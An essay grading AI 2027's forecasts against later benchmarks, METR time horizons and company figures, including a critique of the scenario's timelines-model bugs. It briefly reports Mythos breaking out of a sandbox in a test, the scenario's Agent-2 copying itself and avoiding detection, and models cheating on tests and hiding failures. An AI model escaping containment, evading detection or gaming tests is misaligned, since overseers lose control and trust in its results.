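This confirms the mechanism, but the timing is debatable. FutureSearch compared Mythos to the scenario's description of late 2025, which would make Mythos about four months late. The maintainer of the *AI 2027 Tracker* compared it to Agent-2, which the scenario places in January 2027, and concluded that Mythos was about a year early. From this, the maintainer argued that AI's risks were arriving before the general abilities that were supposed to produce them.

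Mythos falls somewhere between the scenario's "good hacker" and Agent-2. "A good hacker" understates a model that finds thousands of unknown flaws, and the models of 2025 may already have fit that description. AI 2027 comes closest to defining the phrase in a footnote about early 2026, which predicts that the model will match a top professional team on hacking tasks that take such a team four hours. Agent-2 could break into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection, all without help. In one test Mythos did break out of a restricted computer environment and email a researcher, but the researchers had told it to try to escape, and FutureSearch judged that it had not reached Agent-2's level. Its arrival in April 2026 is roughly on schedule, and the tracker's larger argument about risks coming early needs better support than this one case.

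### Bioweapons

AI 2027 claimed that Agent-1 could give "substantial help" to terrorists designing bioweapons. Its authors graded this claim "on track" because OpenAI and Anthropic had both moved to stricter safety levels for biology. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as having "High" capability, and Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards.

A reader commented on the AI Futures Project's post that this left out important nuance. Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3. The studies behind these decisions looked mainly at whether AI helps novices. The reader saw much less evidence that it helps them enough to become dangerous, that it helps with physical laboratory work as well as with work at a computer, or that it gets experts past the hardest steps. The reader argued that raising a novice from 0% to 30% of the necessary skill might not create a real threat.

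OpenAI's documents support the objection. The threshold for "High" is that a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it did not have "definitive evidence" of this and was taking a "precautionary approach". A sensible company activates such safeguards before it is sure it needs them, so the decision shows that OpenAI took the possibility seriously, but not that the help would be "substantial". The evidence from 2025 leaves this prediction undecided.

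The scenario's account of how the company reassures the government held up better, except that OpenBrain's promise depends on the model itself refusing. OpenAI also trained its model to refuse, but it added constant automatic monitoring and procedures for acting against users who broke the rules, both of which work even if the training fails.

### Extreme chatbot incidents

In this chapter, *AI 2027* is more positive about everyday behavior, saying that in ordinary use there are "no longer any incidents so extreme as in 2023–2024". Its examples of such incidents are Google's Gemini telling a user to die and the behavior of "Sydney", the Microsoft Bing chatbot persona that threatened users in 2023. The claim that Agent-1 hides its failures in rigged demonstrations was fairly safe, since *AI 2027* itself mentions that OpenAI researchers had already caught models cheating on tests during training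 to get higher scores.

The claim about extreme incidents was riskier, and an incident in July 2025 may have contradicted it. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". The AI Futures Project accepted that this was as extreme as the earlier cases and listed it as a potential counterexample. Whether it counts is unclear, because a footnote in the scenario limited the prediction to incidents that users had not prompted or encouraged, and Grok's behavior was only partly a response to users.

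The footnote is reasonable, and it was there from the start. Anyone who tries hard enough can get a chatbot to write something vile, and this reveals little about how it normally behaves. But AI 2027 predicted that there would be no such incidents at all, so a single case is enough to refute the prediction, and the footnote doesn't clearly excuse a case in which users were only part of the cause. The prediction was probably wrong, and too optimistic about the AI companies.

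## The benchmark forecasts for computer use and coding

In two footnotes to its mid-2025 chapter, AI 2027 predicts that agents will score 65% on OSWorld, a test of computer use, and 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of coding. Agents reached neither score by the end of August 2025, the deadline the authors had in mind. An agent passed 65% on a revised version of OSWorld five weeks later, but no model passed 85% on SWE-bench Verified until 2026.

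### How OSWorld works

OSWorld consists of 369 small tasks on a Linux desktop, in ordinary programs such as Chrome, the LibreOffice office suite and the image editor GIMP. In one task, a presentation is open and the instruction reads, "Make a duplicate of the last two slides for me, please." The agent receives a screenshot, sends back a mouse or keyboard action written as a line of code, and receives a new screenshot. This repeats until the agent declares the task finished or impossible, or runs out of steps. A script then checks whether the computer is in the right state, regardless of how the agent got there.

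The research group Epoch AI reviewed the benchmark and considered most of the tasks simple. The median task takes six actions, such as clicks or text entries, and the median human needs about two minutes. About 8% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, and the agent passes them by reporting that they can't be done. *OSWORLD* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the test, reported that college students completed 72.36% of the tasks and the best AI model completed 12.24%.

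A year later Operator scored 38%. AI 2027 put a typical skilled human at 70%, so reaching 65% meant gaining 27 points of that 32-point gap in five months.

### When agents reached 65%

The OSWorld team keeps a workbook of results it has checked, and Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces it with dates. Together with the developers' own announcements, it gives this history:

| Date | System | Score | Version of OSWorld |
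|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Operator | 38% | Original |
| Mid-July 2025 | Best published result | 45.2% | Original |
| 4 August 2025 | CoACT-1 | 60.8% | Revised |
| 29 September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.4% | Revised |
| 4 October 2025 | Agent S3 with GPT-5, best of ten attempts | 69.9% | Revised |
| 11 December 2025 | Agent S3 with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, best of ten attempts | 72.6% | Revised |

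The figure for Sonnet 4.5 comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5*, which also reports that the model's predecessor scored 42.2% four months earlier. These scores are hard to interpret without the step limit, because in the OSWorld team's own tests Sonnet 4.5 scored 62.9% with a limit of 100 steps but only 42.9% with a limit of 15.

CoACT-1, built by Salesforce and two American universities, was the best system at the end of August. If the two versions of the benchmark are comparable, scores had risen by 22.8 of the predicted 27 points, or 0.84 times the predicted pace. Agent S3 passed the target 184 days after the scenario was published, rather than the predicted 150, or 0.82 times the predicted pace. On these figures, the forecast was good but slightly too fast.

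The year-end score of 72.6% is just above the human score of 72.36%, a difference of about one task out of the 361 that most developers use (the other eight need a Google account). The human score comes from students who took the original test, and the OSWorld team kept using that score after revising the test. Some of the tasks the students failed may have been faulty, so people would probably do better on the corrected version.

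### Whether the revised OSWorld is the same test

AI 2027 made its forecast about the original OSWorld, but almost all later scores come from OSWorld-Verified, which replaced it on 28 July 2025. According to XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), the benchmark's creators changed it because some tasks had become impossible after websites redesigned their pages or began blocking automated visitors, and because the graders for other tasks rejected correct work. For example, one task asked for double spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document. The empty line between them could reasonably be double-spaced or not, so the corrected grader had to accept both. About ten people spent two months fixing roughly 300 such problems.

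Repairs like these should make a test easier, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 28% to about 36%, but Operator's fell from 38% to 31%. Aaron Staley raised the problem in a comment on *Checking in on AI-2027*. Staley guessed that the best system of early October would have scored about 55.6% on the original test, which would mean progress was 46% slower than predicted. The poster replied that Operator's score had fallen, and Staley withdrew the claim that growth was obviously slower.

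The two models' scores moved by seven or eight points in opposite directions, and the August shortfall was only about four points, so it is unclear whether CoACT-1 would have passed 65% on the original test or missed it by a wide margin. XLANG Lab says it mostly changed the graders and left the tasks alone where it could to keep scores comparable. But Epoch AI found that the July update also changed most of the instructions, and that another 10% had changed since.

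Epoch AI also found that agents can avoid much of the clicking that OSWorld appears to require. About 15% of the tasks need only a terminal, where the user types commands, and in another 30% a short program can replace most of the work on screen. For example, an agent can fill the blank cells of a spreadsheet with a few lines of Python. CoACT-1 and Agent S3 both write code in this way. Writing code is a legitimate way to use a computer, but it helps less with ordering a burrito, so the OSWorld score rose faster than the ability the chapter describes.

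### How SWE-bench Verified works

The 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified come from GitHub, a website where programmers share code and report faults in it. All are in Python, and human reviewers checked them before OpenAI published the set. One comes from Astropy, a library for astronomers, and concerns a function that works out which outputs of a mathematical model depend on which inputs. The function gave wrong answers when one combined model sat inside another, and the programmers who originally fixed it changed a single line. For each problem, the AI being tested receives the report and the code as it stood at the time, and has to find and repair the fault. The evaluator then runs tests that the AI has not seen. Some check that the fault is gone and others that everything else still works, and the AI gets credit only if all of them pass.

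Developers report scores for one attempt per problem and sometimes for several attempts with the best one chosen:

| Date | Model | One attempt | Best of several |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.3% | 70.3% |
| May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.7% | 80.2% |
| 5 August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.5% | 79.4% |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 74.9% | |
| 29 September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2% | 82.0% |
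| End of 2025 | Best reported | 80.9% | |
| By June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | |

GPT-5's 74.9% looks like the best score before the deadline, but the AI Futures Project used Opus 4.1's 74.5%. According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1* (2025), Anthropic tested its models on all 500 problems, while OpenAI reported results on 477. If GPT-5's figure covers those 477, it solved about 357 problems, and its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 71.5% to 76%, depending on the other 23. A chart described in timkellogg.me's *Bluesky Thread* (2025) showed GPT-5 at 72.8%. Both GPT-5's 74.9% and Opus 4.1's 74.5% are about ten points below the prediction, so the choice between them hardly matters.

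A model first reached 85% sometime in the first half of 2026, since the best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9% and gentic.news (2026) listed Opus 4.8 at 88.6% by June. That is four to ten months after the deadline, which gives a pace by time of between 0.33 and 0.55.

### Why the coding forecast was too high

Anthropic's Sonnet models improved steadily from 33.4% in June 2024 to 49.0% in October and 62.3% in February 2025, or about 3.6 points a month. Six more months at that rate would have brought the score to 84% at the end of August, almost exactly what AI 2027 predicted. Sonnet 4, released in May, still fit this trend, but improvement then slowed to little more than one point a month for the rest of the year.

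Scores could not keep rising in a straight line indefinitely, because no score can exceed 100% and the last problems on a test tend to be the hardest or the most defective. In July 2025 Staley doubted that any model would reach 85% in a single attempt by the end of August, partly because Anthropic's Opus model did no better than the smaller Sonnet, which suggested that the remaining problems were difficult.

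The size of the miss depends on the starting value. The best score had covered 19% of the predicted rise when measured from the AI Futures Project's 72%, but about 48% when measured from the public leaderboard's 65%. The 72% almost certainly comes from OpenAI's o3. OpenAI had announced a score of 71.7% for the model in December 2024 but did not release it until two weeks after AI 2027 came out.

Both starting values are defensible. Nobody outside OpenAI could use o3 in early April, and the footnote is about agents that people would actually use. But the score at the deadline is a developer's own figure, obtained with the developer's own setup, so starting from a developer's figure is more consistent. AI Futures Project chose the value that made its own forecast look worse, which seems right. Even with the more favorable value, less than half of the predicted rise had happened by the deadline.

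### One attempt or ten

The two highest OSWorld scores of 2025 and the highest SWE-bench scores all come from systems that try a task several times and submit one result. Choosing the best of several attempts raises a score. Anthropic instead averaged ten trials to get Sonnet 4.5's 77.2%, which makes the number more reliable but no higher.

*Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues, 2025) describes how Agent S3 attempts each task ten times on separate virtual computers. A model writes a short account of what the agent did in each attempt and what changed on the screen. Another model then compares the ten accounts and picks the best, without access to the official grader's verdict. With GPT-5, this raised the score from 62.6% to 69.9%. Most of the difficulty is in choosing the best attempt. With the smaller GPT-5 Mini, a single attempt scored 49.8%, ten attempts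 with an older method of choosing scored 50.4%, and ten attempts with the new method scored 60.2%.

*Checking in on AI-2027* counted scores achieved by choosing among several attempts, because a benchmark measures what a system can do, not what it costs. Staley objected that developers often don't reveal how many attempts they used, so the machine may cost more than a person doing the same job. One attempt by Agent S3 takes about 15 minutes and 35 calls to a language model, for a task that typically takes a person two minutes. Ten attempts need about 350 calls, not counting any used to judge them. Staley also suspected that the model choosing among the attempts might work less well on code outside the benchmark.

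Allowing several attempts seems fair for coding, since a programmer can discard the bad versions of a fix. It is less fair for the scenario's personal assistants, because an agent ordering food can't place several orders and keep only the best one. If only single attempts count, the first checked result above 65% on OSWorld is from 11 December 2025, when Agent S3 with Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 66.0% over five runs. The delay then grows from five weeks to more than three months, and the pace by time falls from 0.82 to 0.60.

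SWE-bench scores rose more slowly than forecast even when several attempts are counted, provided that the starting score counts them too. Staley calculated in October that, on this basis, the forecast implied a rise of about 15 points in five months, from 70.3% to 85%, while the actual rise was about 12 points in six months. That is two points a month instead of three, or 33% slower.

### "Twice as slow" and "weeks late"

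These choices explain most of the disagreement between the two outside scorings. wingspan wrote in mid-July 2025, used the original OSWorld and the public SWE-bench leaderboard, and measured how much of the predicted rise had happened. The SWE-bench score had risen from 65% to about 75%, half of the predicted rise to 85%, which is consistent with "twice as slow". The OSWorld score had risen only 7 of the predicted 27 points, about a quarter, so the same method applied to OSWorld alone would have given closer to four times as slow.

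wingspan was unlucky with the date. ChatGPT agent had just come out, without an OSWorld score, and wingspan guessed that it would fall short of 65%. Within about three weeks the OSWorld team had published its revised test and CoACT-1 had scored 60.8% on it. The post had warned that a single release could change the result, and for OSWorld this is what happened.

In October, the author scored the forecasts by the gap in percentage points and the delay. Sonnet 4.5 scored about 62% on the revised OSWorld and 82% on SWE-bench Verified with several attempts, three points below each target and a month late. A few days later, the author added Agent S3's result, which was above the OSWorld target. The author concluded that every August prediction had been "essentially realized" by the end of September.

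"Weeks late" was a reasonable description of the OSWorld forecast, but it was wrong for SWE-bench Verified, where the best score was still three points short of 85% and rising slowly. Sonnet 4 had already scored 80.2% with several attempts in May, so the best score had risen by only 1.8 points in four months. Staley calculated that at this rate a model would need nearly seven more months to pass 85%, which meant about the end of April 2026. The maintainer of the 53-claim tracker, commenting in 2026, put the crossing 10 to 12 months after the mid-2025 target. For SWE-bench Verified, even "twice as slow" was, if anything, an understatement.

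### What other forecasters expected

AI Digest, a project that explains developments in AI, ran a survey in which 421 people predicted where several benchmarks would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the results:

| Benchmark | Score when people forecast | Median forecast | Result | Share of predicted rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 56% |
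| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |

The starting values for SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench include o3, which OpenAI announced while the survey was open. Some respondents had evidently answered with an older SWE-bench score of 55% in mind. Measured from that score, 78% of the predicted rise took place.

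Like AI 2027, the forecasters predicted too high a score for coding, partly for the same reason. Some argued that companies were working hard on this particular test, and others that scores usually climb fast once they reach the steep part of the curve. Epoch AI found these arguments sensible and was slightly puzzled that the result was not closer to 90%. It advised forecasters as a group not to conclude much from this error.

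AI 2027 predicted progress on computer use more accurately than the survey did. Its forecast of 65% for August was about four points too high, whereas the survey's forecast of 60% for December was more than twelve points too low. Its authors had an advantage, because by April they knew about Operator's score of 38%, while many of the survey's respondents had started from 24.5%.

The survey is not a comparison with skeptics, because AI Digest recruited people mainly through its newsletter and X account, and half of them expected machines that outperform humans at every task by 2030. Epoch AI also wrote its analysis with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. But the respondents who expected such machines only after 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as well as the others, and slightly better on average, though the difference was not statistically significant. Lifland and Ege Erdil, a founder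 of the AI company Mechanize who expects AGI to take decades, disagree more about what high scores mean than about how fast scores will rise. Accurate benchmark forecasts are therefore weak evidence for the rest of the scenario. The respondents' optimism about benchmarks also did not extend to AI companies' revenue, which they underestimated by about half.

### The targets for Agent-1

AI 2027 predicts, in another footnote, scores of 80% on OSWorld, 85% on Cybench and 1.3 on RE-Bench for early 2026, when OpenBrain releases Agent-1 in the scenario. The rule that puts the mid-2025 deadline at the end of August puts this one at the end of April 2026.

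The OSWorld forecast, which was five weeks behind in October 2025, came true with ten days to spare. OpenAI reported 75.0% for GPT-5.4 in March, as a reader noted under the AI Futures Project's grading. Yutori lists Holo3, a model from the French company H Company, at 80.4% on 20 April. That score is the average of two runs with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, so the true figure could be slightly below 80%. If it is, the forecast was still at most about three weeks late, because two agents from Pointer scored 81.5% and 83.6% a month after Holo3.

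AI 2027 gives inconsistent OSWorld scores for a skilled non-expert human, 70% in its footnote about mid-2025 and 80% in the one about early 2026. By either figure, agents now match people at two-minute tasks. XLANG Lab has since released OSWorld 2.0, with 108 tasks that take a skilled human a median of about 1.6 hours, according to Epoch AI. An agent must pass every checkpoint in a task to complete it.

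Cybench consists of tasks from professional hacking competitions that require finding and exploiting a weakness in a program. The forecast uses the version in which the model works through the whole task without hints about the intermediate steps. The best score at the end of 2025 was 82%, three points below the target, with four months left to reach it. The tracker's maintainer wrote in 2026 that newer Claude models had made the results look much stronger, but warned that some figures came from the developer's own reports or covered only part of the test. The target was probably met on time.

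RE-Bench, built by the evaluation group METR, consists of seven open-ended research engineering tasks, such as making a piece of code run faster on an AI chip or fine-tuning a small language model. A model scores 0 on a task if it only matches the performance of the code it starts with, and 1 if it matches a reference result set by human experts. The final score is the average across tasks. AI 2027 treats 1.3 as the level of top experts given eight hours per task.

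The best result for 2025 was 1.13, by Google's Gemini 3 Pro. That score covers only five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thought that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better if tested. The best score rose from 0.61 to 1.13 in a year, or about 0.043 a month. If that rate continued, a model would reach 1.3 around the end of April 2026, on schedule. The tracker's maintainer had seen no clean published result of 1.3 or more, so the prediction remains undecided. Of the three benchmarks, RE-Bench is the closest to the AI research on which the scenario's later chapters depend.

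### How SWE-bench Verified lost its value

In February 2026 OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified was no longer useful, according to Epoch AI's page about the benchmark. Models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

The first defect, *contamination*, is hard to avoid with a public test. The problems and their real solutions are on GitHub, and developers train their models on large amounts of code from the internet. A commenter under wingspan's post had already raised this in July 2025, citing a paper, *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, which argued that models have partly memorized the answers. The original SWE-bench came out in October 2023, before the training cutoffs of most leading models. If newer models have memorized more of the answers than older ones, some of the rise from 72% to 74.5% comes from memorization, and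 coding ability improved even less than the score did.

Faulty tests have the opposite effect on the grade. Suppose that 10% of the problems reject every correct solution except the original programmers' own. A model that solves every problem correctly then scores 90%. To get from 72% to 85%, it has to gain 13 of the remaining 18 points, or 72% of them. On a perfect test, it would need 13 of 28, or 46%. The forecast was therefore more ambitious than it looked. Epoch AI cited estimates that 5% to 10% of the problems are flawed, and across all its own runs it had seen at least one model solve 87% of the benchmark's problems. It doubted that flaws alone had held scores near 80%.

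The two defects also make the eventual success hard to interpret. When a test accepts only the original repair, a model that has memorized it is more likely to pass than one that works out a different but equally good repair. Opus 4.8's score of 88.6% may include both memorized repairs and ones it worked out. The model scored 69.2% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type, so its score on the older test overstates how close it is to solving any software problem.

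AI 2027's coding forecast still missed, since the best model at the deadline was 10.5 points below the predicted score. But the 19% is a poor estimate of how fast coding agents were improving in mid-2025, because it rests on a 2.5-point rise on a test whose exact ceiling is unknown. The authors left both mid-2025 benchmark forecasts out of their August 2026 grading. The defects in SWE-bench Verified would have been a better reason to leave it out than its age. Neither reason is very strong for OSWorld, where the forecast had done well.

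## The forecast for how long a coding task AI can complete

SWE-bench Verified has a fixed maximum score, which makes it a poor guide to when AI will take over a programmer's whole job. For that question, AI 2027 relied on the *time horizon*, which has no maximum. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. The AI 2027 team's grading gives two very different scores for time horizons in 2025, 1.04 and 0.66, because the team's published curve contained a coding error.

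### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (March 2025). METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of software, machine-learning and security tasks as quickly as they can. The length of most tasks is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. METR then has the AI attempt each task six times and fits a logistic curve that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and the 80% time horizon is the length at which it predicts an 80% chance.

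METR's best-known figures use a 50% success threshold, while the AI 2027 forecasts use 80%, which gives much shorter horizons. In August 2025, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of about 25 minutes.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists common misreadings of the measure. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not AI agents, which typically finish several times faster. The AI's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, always failed another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The tasks are tidier than real work, and the people METR times probably take longer than a regular employee would because they lack an employee's background knowledge.

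METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025. Since 2024 it had doubled about every three and a half months, but there were too few models to tell whether the faster rate would last.

### From time horizons to the superhuman coder

The simpler of Lifland and Jurkovic's two models from April 2025 extends METR's trend until it reaches the level of a superhuman coder. It starts from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, which was Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, and a median doubling time of 4.5 months. Each forecaster then chose the horizon that a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic chose 1.5 months of work and Lifland ten years, to allow for the ways in which METR's tasks are easier than a company's real ones. The model adds a few months for the AI to become cheap and fast enough, then shortens the total because AI speeds up the research. (The other model starts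 from RE-Bench scores and adds separate estimates for the remaining obstacles.)

The result depends heavily on the shape of the curve. Under *exponential* growth, every doubling takes the same time. Under *superexponential* growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the forecasters gave this a weight of 45%. In their version, each doubling takes 10% less time, so the first takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third about 3.6. The table shows when each curve reaches a given horizon, before any allowance for AI speeding up research:

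| 80% time horizon | Months needed, constant doubling time | Months needed, each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 1 hour | 9.0 | 8.6 |
| 2 hours | 13.5 | 12.2 |
| 4 hours | 18.0 | 15.5 |
| 256 hours (about 1.5 months of work) | 45.0 | 29.3 |

The two curves are nearly identical for the first year, but the superexponential curve reaches Jurkovic's threshold more than 15 months before the other. It reaches Lifland's threshold, which is 80 times higher, less than eight months later. The superexponential curve reaches infinity after 45 months, because its infinite series of shrinking doubling times adds up to 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months.

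### The curve with a mistake in it

A graph on the AI 2027 website showed METR's measurements and a curve rising toward a superhuman coder in early 2027. According to the caption, each doubling got 15% easier. OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini shortly after publication, and their time horizons fell on the curve. Alexander was pleased that the result seemed to support a prediction. Kokotajlo called it consistent with the superexponential forecast, though "way too early to call".

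In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal pointed out in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that this curve did not come from the timelines model. The model used 10%, not 15%, and the curve didn't fit its own caption. Going from 8 to 16 seconds took about a year and a half, and going from 16 to 30 seconds took about a year, which is a third less. Lifland confirmed that the curve was only meant to give a rough sense of the model. He then compared it with actual simulation runs and agreed that it was not representative.

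*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025) explains the cause, which the authors found themselves months later. They had meant each doubling of the horizon to take 15% less time than the last. On a logarithmic graph, each doubling is an equal step upward, and the code instead applied the 15% reduction to each doubling of the number of steps. Going from four steps to eight multiplies the horizon by 16, and going from eight to sixteen multiplies it by 256. The resulting curve rose too fast in 2025 but reached about the same level as the model's own trajectories at the start of 2027.

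The authors apologized and published a revised graph showing the original curve, the curve they had intended, and trajectories from the real model. They had already corrected a smaller mistake in July by moving Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 30 minutes to 15. Lifland had originally planned to plot a real trajectory but ran out of time before the launch.

### Why 2025 scores both 1.04 and 0.66

By August the erroneous curve was making the forecast look worse than the model behind it. In *tdko's Shortform*, the LessWrong user tdko compared GPT-5's time horizon of 25 minutes with the four hours that the graph showed for the end of 2025. To match the graph, the horizon would have had to grow almost tenfold in under five months, and tdko took this as strong evidence against the superexponential model.

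For its February 2026 grading, the AI Futures Project compared the actual growth of the 80% horizon to the end of 2025 with two curves. Growth was 0.66 times as fast as the erroneous curve predicted and 1.04 times as fast as a central trajectory from the April 2025 model predicted. The central trajectory was the simulation run closest to all the others among those in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, as in the scenario. The two results differ because the erroneous curve put much more of the growth in 2025.

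0.66 is the fairer grade for the published prediction, because readers saw that curve and its authors had pointed to it when new results agreed with it. Forecasters don't normally get to replace a prediction after most of the results are in. But 1.04 better measures whether AI was keeping up with the model's path to a superhuman coder in March 2027. The authors could hardly have picked a flattering trajectory, since the model's code had been public since April and their selection rule was mechanical. They also argue, correctly, that the wrong curve had understated their case in the spring. With the right curve, o3 would have landed above the central trajectory instead of on it.

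Still, a score of 1.04 is weak evidence for or against superexponential growth, because over nine months a curve with shrinking doubling times barely differs from one with a constant doubling time. The 2025 trend was also ambiguous. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated a doubling time of about 135 days for 2025, against 185 for 2024, so progress sped up but without the big jump that had seemed possible. The AI 2027 authors' calculation for GPT-5 depends heavily on the starting date. They got a doubling time of about seven months counting from the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, and about four months counting from the forecasting model's publication on 1 April. The second figure should be about 5.3 months, because they counted 3.2 months from 1 April to 7 August instead of 4.2.

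### The case against the curve, and the reply

titotal's main objection was that neither data nor theory supported the superexponential curve. Because the curve reaches infinity on a date that depends only on the first doubling time and the rate of shrinkage, the starting horizon makes no difference to that date. An AI that could manage only a nanosecond of work in 2025 would still become a superhuman coder before the end of 2029.

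METR had only 11 data points, which many curves can fit. titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable parameters, that matched the past data about equally well. The superexponential curve gave an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months. In a wider set of six curves, each with a plausible excuse for ignoring data points that didn't fit, the superhuman coder arrived anywhere from mid-2026 to 2035, or never.

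titotal also ran the model backward and found that it didn't match its authors' own beliefs about the past. It implied that in 2022 AI research had moved at about 0.6 times the speed it would have had without AI. The authors traced this to another bug. They had estimated that AI sped up research by a factor of 1.1 in early 2025 and would speed it up by a factor of 8.5 at the superhuman-coder stage. For the halfway point, the code took the geometric mean of 1.1 and 8.5, which is 3.06. Lifland had intended to average only the gains, 0.1 and 7.5, and then add one, which gives 1.87. The bug therefore gave AI far too much credit for speeding up research along the way.

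Fixing this bug alone delayed the model's median date for the superhuman coder by nine months. With Lifland's settings, all the corrections together, including some from another critic and some from the authors themselves, moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the chance of arrival by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. The authors paid titotal $500 and called changes of this size normal in a young field. But a correction of more than two years is very large for a model meant to show why 2027 was plausible. It affected Lifland's own forecast less, because he had already set his median at 2030 to allow for things the model left out.

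*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* defends the superexponential curve and argues that the 45% weight given to it was too low. An AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has, by definition, an infinite horizon, which an exponential curve cannot reach in finite time. The response also argues that long projects depend mostly on a common set of skills, such as planning, dividing up the work and noticing mistakes, so an AI that has learned to manage a one-year project may need to learn little more to manage a two-year one. titotal thought the opposite was likely for language models, since there are far more tutorials and worked examples for short tasks than for long ones.

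In response to the nanosecond example, the authors said that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because an AI that weak would be much earlier on the curve. This is a reasonable defense of the general idea, but it means users of the model can't safely change one input by itself. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, an outside review of the dispute, partly supported the authors and found that titotal in places demanded too close a fit with past data.

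The authors agreed with titotal that many different curves fit the measurements, and that the recent speed-up was not strong evidence for their curve. Their case for superexponential growth therefore rested on conceptual arguments, and only later measurements could test it.

### What happened in 2026

METR's tasks were by then becoming too easy. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Changing the tasks alone cut the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89, so the choice of tasks accounts for a fair part of any trend in time horizons. The AI Futures Project adjusted its grading for the new version.

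METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) described the larger task set as nearly saturated too. In January, the longest measured 50% horizon had been about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, according to Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026). Its author, who works at METR, found after a month that forecasts made that January were much too cautious. In May, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, which is so wide because only five of the 228 tasks take people that long.

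METR then built longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported 50% horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Models did worse where success depends on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

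The central trajectory that had matched 2025 so well reaches an 80% horizon of about three work-weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. METR's 27 hours is less than a quarter of that, even at the easier 50% threshold. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 5.5 times its 80% horizon. If the same ratio holds for the best models of November 2026, their 80% horizon is about five hours. The estimate is rough, partly because the tasks have changed, but the gap is much too large for that to matter:

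| Path from 15 minutes in April 2025 | 80% horizon at the end of 2026 | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| METR's long-run trend, doubling every 7 months | 2 hours | 3.0 |
| Estimate from METR's November 2026 figure | about 5 hours | 4.3 |
| Constant doubling time of 4.5 months | about 6 hours | 4.7 |
| Central AI-2027-speed trajectory | about 120 hours | 8.9 |

Measured in doublings, progress since April 2025 has been a little under half as fast as on the central trajectory. At the end of 2025, it had been 1.04 times as fast. Growth didn't slow down in 2026, but the trajectory required it to accelerate sharply, which it didn't do. In early 2026 the best 80% horizon was about 1 hour and 10 minutes, so reaching 120 hours by December would have taken almost seven doublings, or one about every seven weeks. In the model that the authors now use, the horizon for a world on AI 2027's schedule is even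 higher, at about a year of work by the end of 2026.

Actual growth has stayed close to the model's starting rate of one doubling every 4.5 months, but the doubling time has not shrunk as the model predicted. This supports Lifland and Jurkovic's estimate of the doubling time, which was much shorter than METR's long-run trend, but counts against the superexponential curve as they drew it. Growth could still accelerate later, and Lifland's intuition was that the effect would become substantial only at horizons of weeks to months. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the 80% horizon would reach three work-weeks around the spring of 2028.

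## The revenue and valuation forecasts

Revenue kept up with AI 2027's forecasts better than time horizons did. The leading company finished 2025 with revenue slightly above the scenario's figure, and by October 2026 Anthropic was well past the forecast for the end of that year. Valuations were behind the scenario in 2025, nearly caught up in the spring of 2026, and then fell behind again.

### The targets

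A footnote to the early-2026 chapter predicts that AI companies' revenues triple over 2025 and that OpenBrain's valuation reaches $1 trillion. The panel beside the text adds figures for particular months:

| Date | OpenBrain's annualized revenue | OpenBrain's valuation |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | | $500 billion |
| End of 2025 | $18 billion | |
| April 2026 | | $1 trillion |
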